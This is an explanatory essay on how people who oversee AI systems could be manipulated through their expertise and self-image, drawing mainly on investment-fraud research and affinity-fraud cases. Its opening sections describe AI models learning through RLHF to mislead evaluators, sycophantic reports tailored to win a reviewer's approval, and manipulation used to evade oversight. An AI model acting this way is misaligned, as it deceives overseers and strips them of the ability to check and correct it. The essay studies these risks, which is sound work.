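# Manipulation of AI overseers through their expertise, beliefs and self-image

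## Who oversees AI systems, and what tailored manipulation is

AI overseers are the people whose judgement determines how an AI system is trained, whether it is deployed, how closely it is monitored and when it is stopped. Some score a model's answers for an hourly wage, while others approve the release of a model that hundreds of millions of people will use. They mostly read answers, test results, logs and arguments about risk, and AI models now write much of this material. A person or AI system that can manipulate an overseer's judgement can therefore get past the safeguard the overseer provides. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one possible harm of AI manipulation is that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight.

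One would expect such a message to work best when it fits what its reader knows, what she believes and how she sees herself. Many overseers are experts. Researchers don't yet know whether this expertise makes them harder or easier to mislead in this way, and almost no study has tested it directly.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation must appoint particular people to do this, train them, and give them both the understanding to notice problems and the power to act on them. They list spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's duties, so the person responsible for detecting manipulation may also be its target.

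*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which includes only people with systematic preparation who can consciously monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. It excludes rubber-stamping and routine approval that every decision requires, because an overseer in this sense works outside the process and intervenes only when necessary. This definition is too narrow for a study of manipulation. It leaves out a rater whose scores are used in a training run and a reviewer whose signature permits a release, because both are required parts of the process, but somebody could want to influence their judgements too.

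### What overseers decide

Raters work at the earliest stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they score or compare a model's answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, then train the first model further towards answers that the reward model rates highly. A single score has almost no effect, but thousands together determine what kind of answer the finished model tends to give, including any mistakes the raters share.

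Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, and red-teamers attack it to find failures that ordinary tests miss. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, automated tests come first, as proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. Consultations, expensive outside evaluations and red-teaming by human experts add to the evidence. People then decide whether the model has reached that tier, making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

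Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Release is one of several stages that require a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal use and public deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months earlier, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. Judging an argument takes a different skill from running a test, and the reviewer has to be able to resist a text written to convince.

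Some reviewers come from outside the AI company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March METR (2026) judged that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from that model, or a weaker one, automating research and development. In the original version of a second review, in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Since April 2026 Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, request such external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI has instead placed assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts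 of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Once an AI system is in use, people oversee it at several levels. Gaube and colleagues give an example from medicine. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer reads patients' reports and can order the retraining.

Researchers who check AI-written code, experiments and papers are also overseers, though few are called that. They decide which results other people build on. When the research is about AI itself, an error they miss can end up in the next model or safety test.

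### Four histories behind one signature

Suppose an evaluator asks an AI agent to review the logs of a safety test. She has doubts about the test, but signs off after reading the agent's report that the model passed. An observer sees a confident report and an approval.

The agent may have misread a file, an honest error that any other reader would also have received. Or she may have mentioned that she expected a pass, and the agent told her what she expected to hear. This is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. If the report pointed to the relevant lines of the log, and she opened them and found that they supported the conclusion, then good reasons persuaded her and nothing went wrong. It was manipulation if the report persuaded her mainly by appealing to her haste, or to her wish to be someone who sees the point quickly, rather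 than to the evidence.

Honest error and sycophancy need no intent, and training alone can even produce answers that mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares one model before and after RLHF. Human approval of its answers rose, but correctness did not necessarily rise, and evaluators accepted more wrong answers as right. On a question-answering task, they more often did so with complete confidence; on a programming task, they accepted the additional wrong programs mainly with 75 per cent confidence. A version of the model that the researchers optimised for a different reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the fault lay in the training signal. The training rewarded approval, and answers could sometimes win approval because evaluators missed their flaws. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*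 (2023) classes this as a fundamental problem with the method rather than a tractable one. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

For the purposes of oversight, manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement rather than by giving good reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it similarly, adding that manipulation often operates covertly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, and from coercion, which restricts a person's options by force. It treats deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

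There is no generally agreed definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes definitions that depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, all of which are hard to make measurable. It concluded that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. A definition based on mechanism avoids having to settle what a model intends. Its drawback is that a sycophantic answer can count as manipulative, because flattery that wins an approval also works through a weakness.

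A single signature in a file isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but someone can do so by running the agent again on the same logs for a colleague who expects the model to fail. An agent that made an honest error reports a pass again. A sycophantic agent leans towards reporting a failure. A manipulative agent with a fixed aim keeps its conclusion but changes its approach to suit the new reader. If the original reasons were good, the colleague reaches the same verdict from the log alone.

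Tailoring means fitting a message to the recipient's knowledge, beliefs or self-image, which is their picture of their own competence, values and standing. It is harmless in itself, and every good teacher does it. It becomes a problem for oversight when it replaces reasons, so that the reader accepts a claim because they already believed something similar, or because doubting it would make them think less of themselves.

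Evaluators sometimes approve bad work without being manipulated. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues report that in aviation and monitoring work, this bias has led operators to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice. An evaluator with the same bias would also have approved the agent's report if the error in it had been honest, so her approval is weak evidence that she was manipulated.

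### What "more exposed" means

The claim that experts are more exposed to manipulation runs several claims together. A formula pulls them apart:

**expected harm = P(approached) × P(yields if approached) × P(not caught if yielded) × damage**

P(approached) is exposure, the chance that a manipulative message reaches the person. P(yields if approached) is susceptibility. The chance that nobody catches the mistake depends on colleagues, records and second reviews. Damage is the harm that results if the mistake goes uncorrected.

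Some experimental evidence supports keeping exposure and susceptibility separate. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants either read one-sided information cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how many people give way.

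Experts could well score high on the first and last terms of the formula and low on susceptibility. They make the decisions worth influencing, and anyone can learn what they think from their papers and talks. Their mistakes also do more damage, because a release or a safety finding depends on their judgment. The invented figures below show how this can work out for a rater and an expert release reviewer.

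| | Rater | Release reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| P(approached) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| P(yields if approached) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| P(not caught if yielded) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage (arbitrary units) | 10 | 100 |
| Expected harm | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The reviewer is four times as hard to fool but four times as likely to face an attempt. These differences cancel, so the result depends on the tenfold difference in damage.

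Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If an overseer yields to one attempt in twenty, and the attempts are independent, the chance of yielding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 64 per cent after twenty. This probably understates the risk from a model in training, because training reinforces whatever worked before. The low damage figure for raters is also doubtful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and the reward model can learn a weakness that many raters share as if it were a preference.

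The chance of catching a mistake depends more on the team than on the individual. A second reader can improve it, and deference to a senior colleague can ruin it. Timing also matters. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, ties the category to things like influence operations and election interference, and thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing models beforehand. That may be sensible for protecting the public, but if a release reviewer has been misled, monitoring catches the mistake only after the release. The company's framework comes closer to the overseer's problem in its loss of control category, where one example of a middle-tier capability is inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review.

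### Does expertise protect or endanger?

The main dispute is about how susceptible experts are to manipulation. One hypothesis is that expertise protects them because they can check content. A specialist knows which numbers are plausible and which step in an argument usually hides the mistake, and so can test a claim that a layperson could judge only by its tone. Reviewing for a living also helps, because professional reviewers expect to find errors and their reputations suffer when they miss one. If this hypothesis is right, experts' advantage should be largest when claims can be checked and there is time to check them, and smaller outside their own field.

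The rival hypothesis is that expertise makes overseers easier to manipulate, because experts trust their own judgement and have an identity to defend. People check less when they feel confident, so an expert who feels sure may skip a check she would be good at. Someone known for rigour also has more to lose by admitting a mistake, and may defend a bad verdict longer than a novice would. She is unlikely to see praise for her competence as flattery, since much of it is true. If this hypothesis is right, experts will check less often than their skill warrants, feel surer when they are wrong, and change their minds late.

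In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, the science writer Requarth (2026) takes seriously the strongest argument that expertise does protect people. A neuroscientist who asks an AI model for comments on a grant proposal can tell when the science is wrong. But he argues that noticing a wrong suggestion is a different mental operation from noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has shifted, and that a person can reject every suggestion and still come away thinking about different questions. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be an exception. He also allows that science may select for people who resist influence better than most, but nobody has yet tested this by following scientists who use AI over time.

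Both hypotheses could be true, but of different messages. An expert can use her knowledge to spot a false claim in her field, but a slanted framing built from true claims contains no false claim for her to spot. An experiment could settle the matter by giving experts and non-experts the same oversight job, sending each person messages tailored to them, some with checkable errors and some without, and recording who checked, who yielded and how sure they felt.

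### The nearest evidence

Short of that experiment, the case has to rest on neighbouring research, and each kind lacks something that an overseer's situation has.

| Kind of evidence | What it shares with the overseer's case | What it mostly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of fraud victims | Real deceivers, real losses, people with more and less knowledge | AI, and decisions on an institution's behalf |
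| Records of affinity fraud, which spreads through a group by using its members' trust in one another | Shared identity in place of checking | AI, and the attempts that failed |
| Cases of experts deceived in their own field | Experts with a reputation at stake | A count of the experts who were not taken in |
| Experiments on expert judgement and wrong machine advice | Experts, with a controlled comparison | Advice fitted to the person |
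| Experiments on flattery and agreement | An appeal to self-image, often by an AI model | Expert participants with a duty to judge |
| Tests of whether AI models adapt to the person they address | The tailoring itself | A human verdict that changes as a result |
| Persuasion experiments | A measure of what tailoring adds | Technical decisions by specialists |
| Studies of people checking AI work | The overseer's actual task | A message that aims at the checker |
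| Studies of groups | The chance that a colleague catches the mistake | A manipulator |
| Trials of training and procedures | Remedies under test | Tailored messages from a capable model |

The studies of people checking AI work come closest to the job of overseeing AI. Fraud surveys cover a very different setting, but they include people who lost their own money to someone who meant to take it, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

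## Surveys of fraud victims: does knowledge protect?

The idea that educated people are prone to investment fraud comes largely from the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). NASD later became part of FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, and the FINRA Foundation has paid for much of the research since. For the 2006 study, researchers interviewed 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud and 150 randomly chosen non-victims. The investment victims scored higher than the non-victims on eight financial literacy questions, though the researchers had expected them to know less. They outscored even the non-victims who were probably active investors. They also had more education and higher incomes, and more often said they relied on their own experience and knowledge when making financial decisions. The lottery victims, by contrast, had less education than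 the non-victims and more often lived alone.

The researchers confirmed that every victim had lost at least $1,000, a strength that most later surveys lack. But the victims came from non-random lists, and they were more willing than other people to hear out an unknown salesperson.

The same team analysed 128 recordings of calls in which fraudsters thought they were talking to an elderly customer but were talking to an investigator. The fraudsters tailored their approach to the person they thought was on the line. The recordings can't show how much this helped, because the investigators were never going to pay.

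Later researchers compared victims with other investors, so both groups owned investments. Deliema, Shadel and colleagues (2020), in *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud*, surveyed 214 victims and 813 investors by telephone. The victims traded stocks more often and had bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. AARP, an American organisation for older people, published figures that probably come from the same interviews. Of the victims, 58 per cent received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32 per cent of investors in general, and 42 per cent made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11 per cent. Because victims received more offers, greater exposure could explain some of what looks like weak judgement.

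Kieffer and Mottola (2016), in *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, tried to separate receiving fraudulent offers from losing money to them. They surveyed 1,721 Americans aged 40 and over, who read descriptions of nine kinds of offer that are often fraudulent and reported which kinds they had received and whether they had lost a significant amount of money. A tenth counted as victims. In the first analysis, people with a college degree had 42 per cent higher odds of being victims. But college-educated people had also received more offers, and education no longer made a significant difference after Kieffer and Mottola adjusted for attitudes, financial literacy and the number of kinds of offer a person had received. Each extra kind multiplied the odds of being a victim by 1.84.

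By contrast, people who did better on a five-question financial literacy quiz were still more likely to be victims after the adjustment. Kieffer and Mottola suggest that overconfidence could explain this, if people who know more also come to feel invulnerable. They cite a 2014 study of older Americans by Gamble, Boyle, Yu and Bennett, which found that overconfidence was a risk factor for financial fraud. The study did not establish that overconfidence explains the link between literacy and fraud, so Kieffer and Mottola's suggestion remains a guess.

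### Surveys in which knowledge helped

The FINRA Foundation's *New Fraud Research* summarises a 2019 survey, *Exposed to Scams*, with the opposite result. The survey covered more than 1,000 Americans and Canadians who had encountered a scam and reported it to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Nearly half had ignored the scammer, and nearly a quarter had lost money, $600 on average. People with low financial literacy and people under financial strain were more likely to lose money.

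A 2021 study by Engels, Kumar and Philip also suggests that knowledge helps. It covered 5,500 US residents and found that those with more financial knowledge were better at detecting fraud, according to *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025). Prudent habits such as budgeting and paying bills on time were not enough. However, the fraud was unauthorised access to people's accounts. To detect it, people have to notice a transaction they didn't make, and nobody is trying to persuade them that nothing is wrong. The study therefore supports the idea that experts are better at checking, but it provides little evidence about whether they resist persuasion.

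Knowing about a particular deception seems to help too. In a FINRA Foundation (2026) survey that asked Americans to describe types of fraud in their own words, people with higher financial literacy named more types, and awareness of certain schemes was associated with avoiding losses. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, the FINRA Foundation compared four types of consumer scam and found that most risk factors varied between them. Not having heard of the scam before was one of the few they shared. In an experiment, Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) found that short online lessons helped people recognise fraudulent investments for at least three months.

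If this carries over to AI oversight, a reviewer who knows machine learning well may still need to learn how AI models mislead reviewers.

### Why the surveys disagree

Whether knowledge appears to protect people from fraud depends on whom the researchers interview. Suppose that 1,000 investors know a lot about finance and 1,000 others know little. Fraudsters approach 400 of the knowledgeable investors, and 40 (10 per cent) yield. They approach only 100 of the others, and 20 (20 per cent) yield.

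| | Knowledgeable investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Never approached | 600 | 900 |
| Approached, did not yield | 360 | 80 |
| Approached, yielded | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Knowledgeable investors are half as susceptible as the others, yet they make up two thirds of the 60 victims.

One researcher compares the victims with everyone else. She finds that 67 per cent of victims are knowledgeable, compared with 49 per cent of non-victims, and concludes that knowledge is dangerous. A colleague interviews only the 500 people whom fraudsters approached. He finds that 67 per cent of victims are knowledgeable, compared with 82 per cent of those who resisted, and concludes that knowledge protects. Both sets of figures are correct, but her non-victims include people whom no fraudster approached. The 2006 study resembles her survey, while *Exposed to Scams* resembles his because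 everyone in it had encountered a scam.

The knowledgeable group has more victims whenever its greater exposure outweighs its lower susceptibility. Here it is four times as exposed and half as susceptible. Likewise, if most misled AI overseers turned out to be experts, that alone wouldn't show that expertise makes people easier to mislead.

If exposure were the only reason literate people are overrepresented among victims, the link should have disappeared or reversed when Kieffer and Mottola adjusted for it, but it did neither. Their adjustment was rough, though. It counted kinds of offer, so fifty calls about one kind of investment counted the same as one call, and it couldn't account for how much money people had available to lose. Still, the remaining link is the best evidence in these surveys that knowledge might do some harm.

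The type of fraud also matters. Investment fraud selects for people who know something about investing, because someone who would never buy a security can't lose money on a fake one. Consumer scams don't, since almost anyone can lose $600 in a bad online purchase. An overseer's situation is closer to investment fraud, because a misleading report reaches her in the field she works in. But Kieffer and Mottola also cite a 2008 AARP survey in Colorado in which higher literacy went with more consumer fraud, so the distinction doesn't always hold.

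### Measured and self-rated knowledge

How much people know and how much they think they know can have opposite effects on their risk of being defrauded. Researchers usually measure actual knowledge with a quiz and perceived knowledge by asking people to rate themselves. If they measure only one, they may mistake it for the other.

For *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked 1,004 American adults whether they would invest in an opportunity that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 per cent a year for five years. No legitimate investment can promise this, but 63 per cent said they definitely or probably would invest. Of all respondents, 71 per cent were confident that they could identify a fraud before it cost them anything. At least 34 per cent (71 + 63 − 100) must therefore have been confident that they could identify a fraud and still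 said they would invest.

On this question, investors were more likely than non-investors to accept the offer (72 per cent compared with 52), and people earning over $100,000 were more likely to accept it than people earning under $50,000 (74 per cent compared with 58). When Fontes and colleagues asked about real losses in the past year, the order by income reversed, with 10 per cent of the high earners having lost money to fraud compared with 19 per cent of the low earners. The higher acceptance rates may not mean that experience and success make people gullible, because respondents risked nothing by saying yes to a pollster, and people with money to invest may be more willing to do so.

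The choice of answers also affects the results. The FINRA Foundation's *Investors in the United States* (2025) put the same offer to 2,861 investors, who could answer yes, no or don't know. Only 50 per cent said yes, and 30 per cent said don't know. The poll let people answer "probably yes", which may have attracted many who were unsure.

This larger survey shows the difference between measured and self-rated knowledge more clearly. The FINRA Foundation reports that 36 per cent of investors who scored well on its knowledge quiz would have taken the offer, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored poorly. Among investors who rated their own knowledge highly, 51 per cent would have taken it or could not recognise it as suspect, about the same as in the whole sample, so a high self-rating went with no protection.

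The quiz results suggest a reason. Investors answered eleven questions, and the table gives the average number of answers in each category. The last column is calculated from these averages and excludes "don't know" answers.

| Self-rated knowledge | Correct | Incorrect | Don't know | Correct, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63% |
| Neutral | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 60% |
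| Low | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 59% |

Investors with a high opinion of themselves got more questions right, mostly because they attempted more. Their answers were only slightly more likely to be correct than other investors' answers. Admitting that she doesn't know is useful for an overseer because it prompts her to open the log or ask a colleague, which a confident wrong answer does not.

Ko, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers*, used the same survey to study the 29 per cent of investors who rely on social media for investment decisions. These people knew slightly less than other investors, with 42 per cent of quiz answers correct compared with 47 per cent. Yet 63 per cent of them rated their knowledge highly, compared with 53 per cent of the others. They also reported more fraud:

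| | Social media users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that a fraudster had targeted them in the past year | 13% | 3% |
| Lost money, among those targeted | 68% | 29% |
| Lost money, among everyone (calculated) | about 9% | about 1% |

Users were roughly four times as exposed and more than twice as susceptible, which makes them about ten times as likely to have lost money. Exposure and susceptibility both raised their risk here, whereas in the worked example the two had opposite effects.

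These loss rates are based on only about 170 investors, the 6 per cent of the sample who reported an attempt, and perhaps 60 of them were non-users. The rates are probably also too high, because people who lost money are more likely to remember the approach than people who hung up.

Ko and colleagues link the losses to overconfidence, but the data can't isolate its effect because users were also younger, less wealthy and far more likely to invest for entertainment. Users were still more likely to lose money after the researchers adjusted for investment knowledge, age and other factors, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the losses.

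The users also consulted an average of 7.6 out of ten other sources of information, compared with 4.0 for non-users, and 36 per cent had looked up the background of a financial professional, compared with 14 per cent of non-users. They may have begun to check after being cheated, or the extra sources, many of them apps, podcasts and online videos, may have repeated the same bad advice. In either case, the number of sources a person consults is a poor measure of how well she has checked a claim.

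Rand and colleagues found a similar puzzle in answers from 1,989 investors in the 2018 edition of the survey. They sorted people into three groups (high knowledge, low knowledge with high confidence, and low knowledge with low confidence) and looked in each for attitudes and habits that earlier research had found among fraud victims. The overconfident investors trusted market regulation more, felt more comfortable making decisions and accepted more risk. But they also worried more about fraud and were the most likely to run background checks. The high-knowledge investors traded most often and held the most stocks.

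The survey that Rand and colleagues used did not ask whether anyone had lost money to fraud, so their data don't support their conclusion that knowledgeable investors, too, are at increased risk. Even if frequent trading is common among victims, most people who trade frequently could still be safe. The researchers themselves point out that holding more stocks can be a sensible way to earn a higher return.

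Wealth Professional's *Research reveals certain behaviours and beliefs that make people more susceptible to fraud* (2021) describes a study by the FINRA Foundation and the Better Business Bureau of beliefs that raise the risk. One of these beliefs, that asking too many questions can make a person seem ignorant, bears directly on self-image. A senior reviewer has more reason than a novice to fear looking ignorant, though the study didn't examine reviewers.

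### What one round of questions cannot show

All these surveys questioned people once, usually after any fraud had happened. A victim who scores well on a quiz may have read up on finance because she lost money. In the poll by Fontes and colleagues, only 42 per cent of people who had lost money were confident of spotting fraud, compared with 76 per cent of the rest. Losing money probably made them less confident, although the figures could also mean that confidence protects people. To find out, researchers would have to test people before any fraud and follow them afterwards.

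Many victims also don't report their losses, even to an interviewer. When the 2006 researchers questioned verified victims, between 20 and 60 per cent admitted losing money to fraud, depending on how the question was asked. Such underreporting can hide a real difference between groups. In the worked example, if 30 per cent of knowledgeable victims admitted their loss and 60 per cent of the others did, a survey would find twelve victims in each group. Nobody knows whether knowledgeable people are less willing to admit a loss, but they may find it more embarrassing.

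Reported exposure is just as uncertain. Six per cent of investors in the 2024 survey said they had been targeted for investment fraud in the past year. In the 2025 poll, 90 per cent of adults had received a communication they suspected was part of a scam. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to show that reported exposure depends heavily on what people count as an attempt. An expert who recognises more attempts will report more, and so will seem more exposed and less susceptible than she is.

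"Knowledgeable" also describes a lower level of expertise in these surveys than in AI oversight. Rand and colleagues put 55 per cent of their sample in the high-knowledge group, although only a little over a third of investors had answered more than half of the quiz correctly. About a third of the high-knowledge group must therefore have answered no more than half of the questions correctly. None of the comparisons looks separately at people who assess investments for a living.

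Finally, the surveys treat respondents as separate individuals, although fraud that spreads through a community depends on introductions by friends. Kieffer and Mottola cite a survey in which 34 per cent of people who had put money into a fraudulent investment had met the seller through a friend.

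## Records of affinity fraud: when shared identity replaces checking

Buyers trust a friend's introduction to a seller more when all three belong to the same church, profession or political movement. In affinity fraud, the fraudster relies on that shared membership instead of evidence that the investment is sound. Members may skip a check because someone they trust seems to have made it already, so they needn't be more gullible than anyone else to be defrauded.

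The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has prosecuted many affinity frauds, and its *Investor Bulletin* on the subject explains how they work. The fraudster belongs to the group he targets, or pretends to. He gets a respected member to recommend the investment, and members pass the recommendation on to one another. Many of the frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so early investors who recommend the investment can truthfully say they have been paid. When the payments stop, victims often try to settle the matter within the group instead of going to the authorities, particularly if a leader had vouched for the scheme.

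According to the SEC's *Affinity Fraud* (2013), group leaders who recommend a fraudulent investment are often victims themselves. A listener who watches such a leader for signs of lying will find none, because the leader believes the recommendation.

### What prosecuted schemes have in common

In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015) studied 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme had 150 investors, raised $14.7 million and lasted 3.1 years. In its filings, the SEC mentioned the fraudster's family or friends as victims in 11 per cent of cases, a shared religion in 10 per cent and a shared ethnic background in 7 per cent. These are probably undercounts, because the researchers recorded no link when the SEC didn't mention one.

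They then estimated how each feature of a scheme related to its duration and to the money it raised, holding the other features constant. They used logarithms, so a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected duration by *e*ᵇ. The coefficient for each affinity link was 0.184, so a scheme with one link lasted about 20 per cent longer than a similar scheme with none (*e*^0.184 ≈ 1.20), or roughly seven months longer for a scheme of median length. The percentages below come from the same calculation.

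| Feature of the scheme | Duration | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Each affinity link | 20% longer | No significant difference |
| Elderly victims | 35% longer | No significant difference |
| Advertising in mass media | 40% shorter | No significant difference |
| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | No significant difference | 61% more |

The paper's abstract also links affinity to more money raised and a larger cut for the fraudster, but neither association was statistically significant in the full results. In the formula for expected harm, these findings mostly concern the chance that nobody catches the mistake. Shared identity may keep investors loyal, discourage complaints or make a scheme harder for regulators to find. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't measure whether members of a close group are more likely to give in in the first place.

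Stronger communities don't always have more fraud. Utah, where many people belong to the same church, had 5.6 schemes per million residents, more than any other state. But when Deason and colleagues compared all the states and adjusted for population, age, income and other factors, their main model showed fewer schemes in states with more religious adherents.

### Madoff's clients and the professionals around him

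Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until he confessed to his family in December 2008. Estimates of the losses range from $10 billion to $50 billion, partly because some include fictitious profits. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) reports that about half of his clients lost nothing. Many people could therefore honestly report a good experience with him over the years, but a withdrawal that arrives on time shows only that the money was available that day, not that any investment exists.

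Madoff was Jewish and found many of his clients through Jewish social and charitable circles. The Forward's *The Jewish Roots of Madoff's Crime*, a review of a book by the journalist Diana Henriques, gives a key role to four wealthy businessmen who had opened accounts by the end of the 1970s. One of them, Stanley Chais, handed Madoff his children's trust funds and persuaded others to join a feeder fund, which pooled their money and passed it to Madoff. Yeshiva University and the Elie Wiesel Foundation also invested. Anyone who knew these institutions had invested could reasonably have assumed that the trustees had looked into Madoff.

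Many of Madoff's victims also invested with him through professionals. Fairfield Greenwich Advisors ran the largest feeder fund and reportedly had over $7.5 billion with him. Whatever due diligence (investigation before investing) the firm did, it did not keep that money out of a Ponzi scheme. That one failure affected everyone who invested through the fund.

The financial analyst Harry Markopolos has described giving the SEC evidence of Madoff's fraud on three occasions, beginning in 2000. The SEC regulated Madoff's firm as an investment adviser, but as Gurun and colleagues point out, it did not act until Madoff's son turned him in. The SEC was responsible for checking the firm and had an outsider's analysis to start from. Madoff's standing in the industry may have protected him, though ordinary bureaucratic failure could also explain the SEC's inaction.

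In a 2010 working paper, the economists Owens and Shores tested whether social networks help explain who invested with Madoff. This account follows an anonymous online summary, The Madoff Case's *A Map of Trust*. Owens and Shores compared the number of victims in US counties with two measures of Jewish networks: the Jewish share of religious adherents, and the revenue of Jewish non-profits relative to other religious ones. After adjusting for income, education, age and other factors, they found more victims per head in counties with denser networks. People who lived far from Manhattan and Palm Beach, the centres of Madoff's social life, were generally less likely to be victims, but distance made little difference where these networks were strong.

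The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the networks mattered. The results also don't separate exposure to the fraud from susceptibility to it. People in these networks were more likely to hear about Madoff, and a fraudster from another community would have had victims in other places. The results are therefore no evidence that Jewish investors were unusually trusting.

Owens and Shores also found a weaker relationship for non-profits than for individuals. They thought formal procedures had partly replaced personal trust, since non-profits tend to hire investment consultants, hold trustee meetings and write investment policies. If so, procedure helps even inside a close group. But trustees may also have contacts far beyond their own county, which a comparison of counties would miss.

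### First Liberty and the appeal to conviction

Affinity fraud can exploit an identity people choose, such as a political cause, as well as an ethnic one. First Liberty Building & Loan, a lender in Newnan, Georgia, raised money from people who shared such a cause. Its founder, Edwin Brant Frost IV, presented it as a politically conservative, Christian company that made short-term loans to small businesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newnan Businessman Sentenced for over $76 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026). He promised investors between 8 and 18 per cent. Many of the loans defaulted, and by 2021 he was paying existing investors with new investors' money. The SEC's *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025) puts the fraud at $140 million or more, involving about 300 investors. Prosecutors later put the losses at over $76 million. Frost pleaded guilty,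 and in October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

First Liberty initially raised money from friends and family, then began soliciting the public more widely in 2024, the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) reported. Conservative radio programmes and podcasts promoted the company. One host called the Frosts "a good Christian family" and said he knew them personally, according to Christianity Today (2025). A couple who heard him vouch for the family invested $450,000. Another investor told AJC (2025) that the company's political connections had once reassured him.

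These endorsements concerned the family's character and politics. A host could know the Frosts well without knowing whether any borrower was repaying a loan.

The company also presented the investment as a way for people to act on their beliefs. It told investors they would "grow the patriot economy", and Alabama Daily News quotes a remark that the investment was "how we fund our movement". Investors may have found it harder to ask questions as a result, because requesting the loan records could look like a lack of commitment to the cause. Some political leaders had further reasons for goodwill. One Alabama politician who lost money had also received $55,000 for his campaigns. Investigators found that Frost had spent $570,000 of investors' money on political contributions, according to ABC News' *Prominent Georgia Republican gets 15 years in prison* (2026).

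Some people with financial experience still invested. *Day of reckoning comes for financier who fleeced the flock* (Torpy, 2026) describes a victim who had worked in the finance industry. Alabama Public Radio (2025) interviewed a real estate broker who had put in $600,000 after hearing the company promoted on talk shows. Two people out of 300 are too few to show how often experts fall for such fraud, but their cases suggest why knowledge may not have been enough. A high return on a risky loan is plausible, unlike a guaranteed 25 per cent a year. An investor would have needed evidence about the loans themselves to discover the fraud.

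After the collapse, only twelve victims attended a meeting that Georgia's secretary of state held for them, according to The Citizen's *First Liberty Victims Press Secretary of State for Accountability*. Age and distance may have kept others away, but some were probably ashamed. A 93-year-old man who had lost $1.3 million told AJC (2026) that he could understand why some victims didn't want to be seen. Another victim, a Christian conservative quoted by Torpy, had taught his children that people who don't work don't get paid, and now worried that they thought he was crazy. The company had appealed to his self-image as a Christian conservative, which also made the loss harder for him to admit.

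Some of the group stayed loyal to Frost. Dozens of his supporters filled half the courtroom at his sentencing, and the judge had received more than 80 letters asking for leniency.

First Liberty collapsed in June 2025, the year after it began advertising widely. That fits the finding by Deason and colleagues that schemes advertised in mass media end sooner. Publicity may attract regulators, but a scheme running out of money also has more reason to advertise, so First Liberty could have advertised because it was already failing.

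### Warnings spread through the same networks

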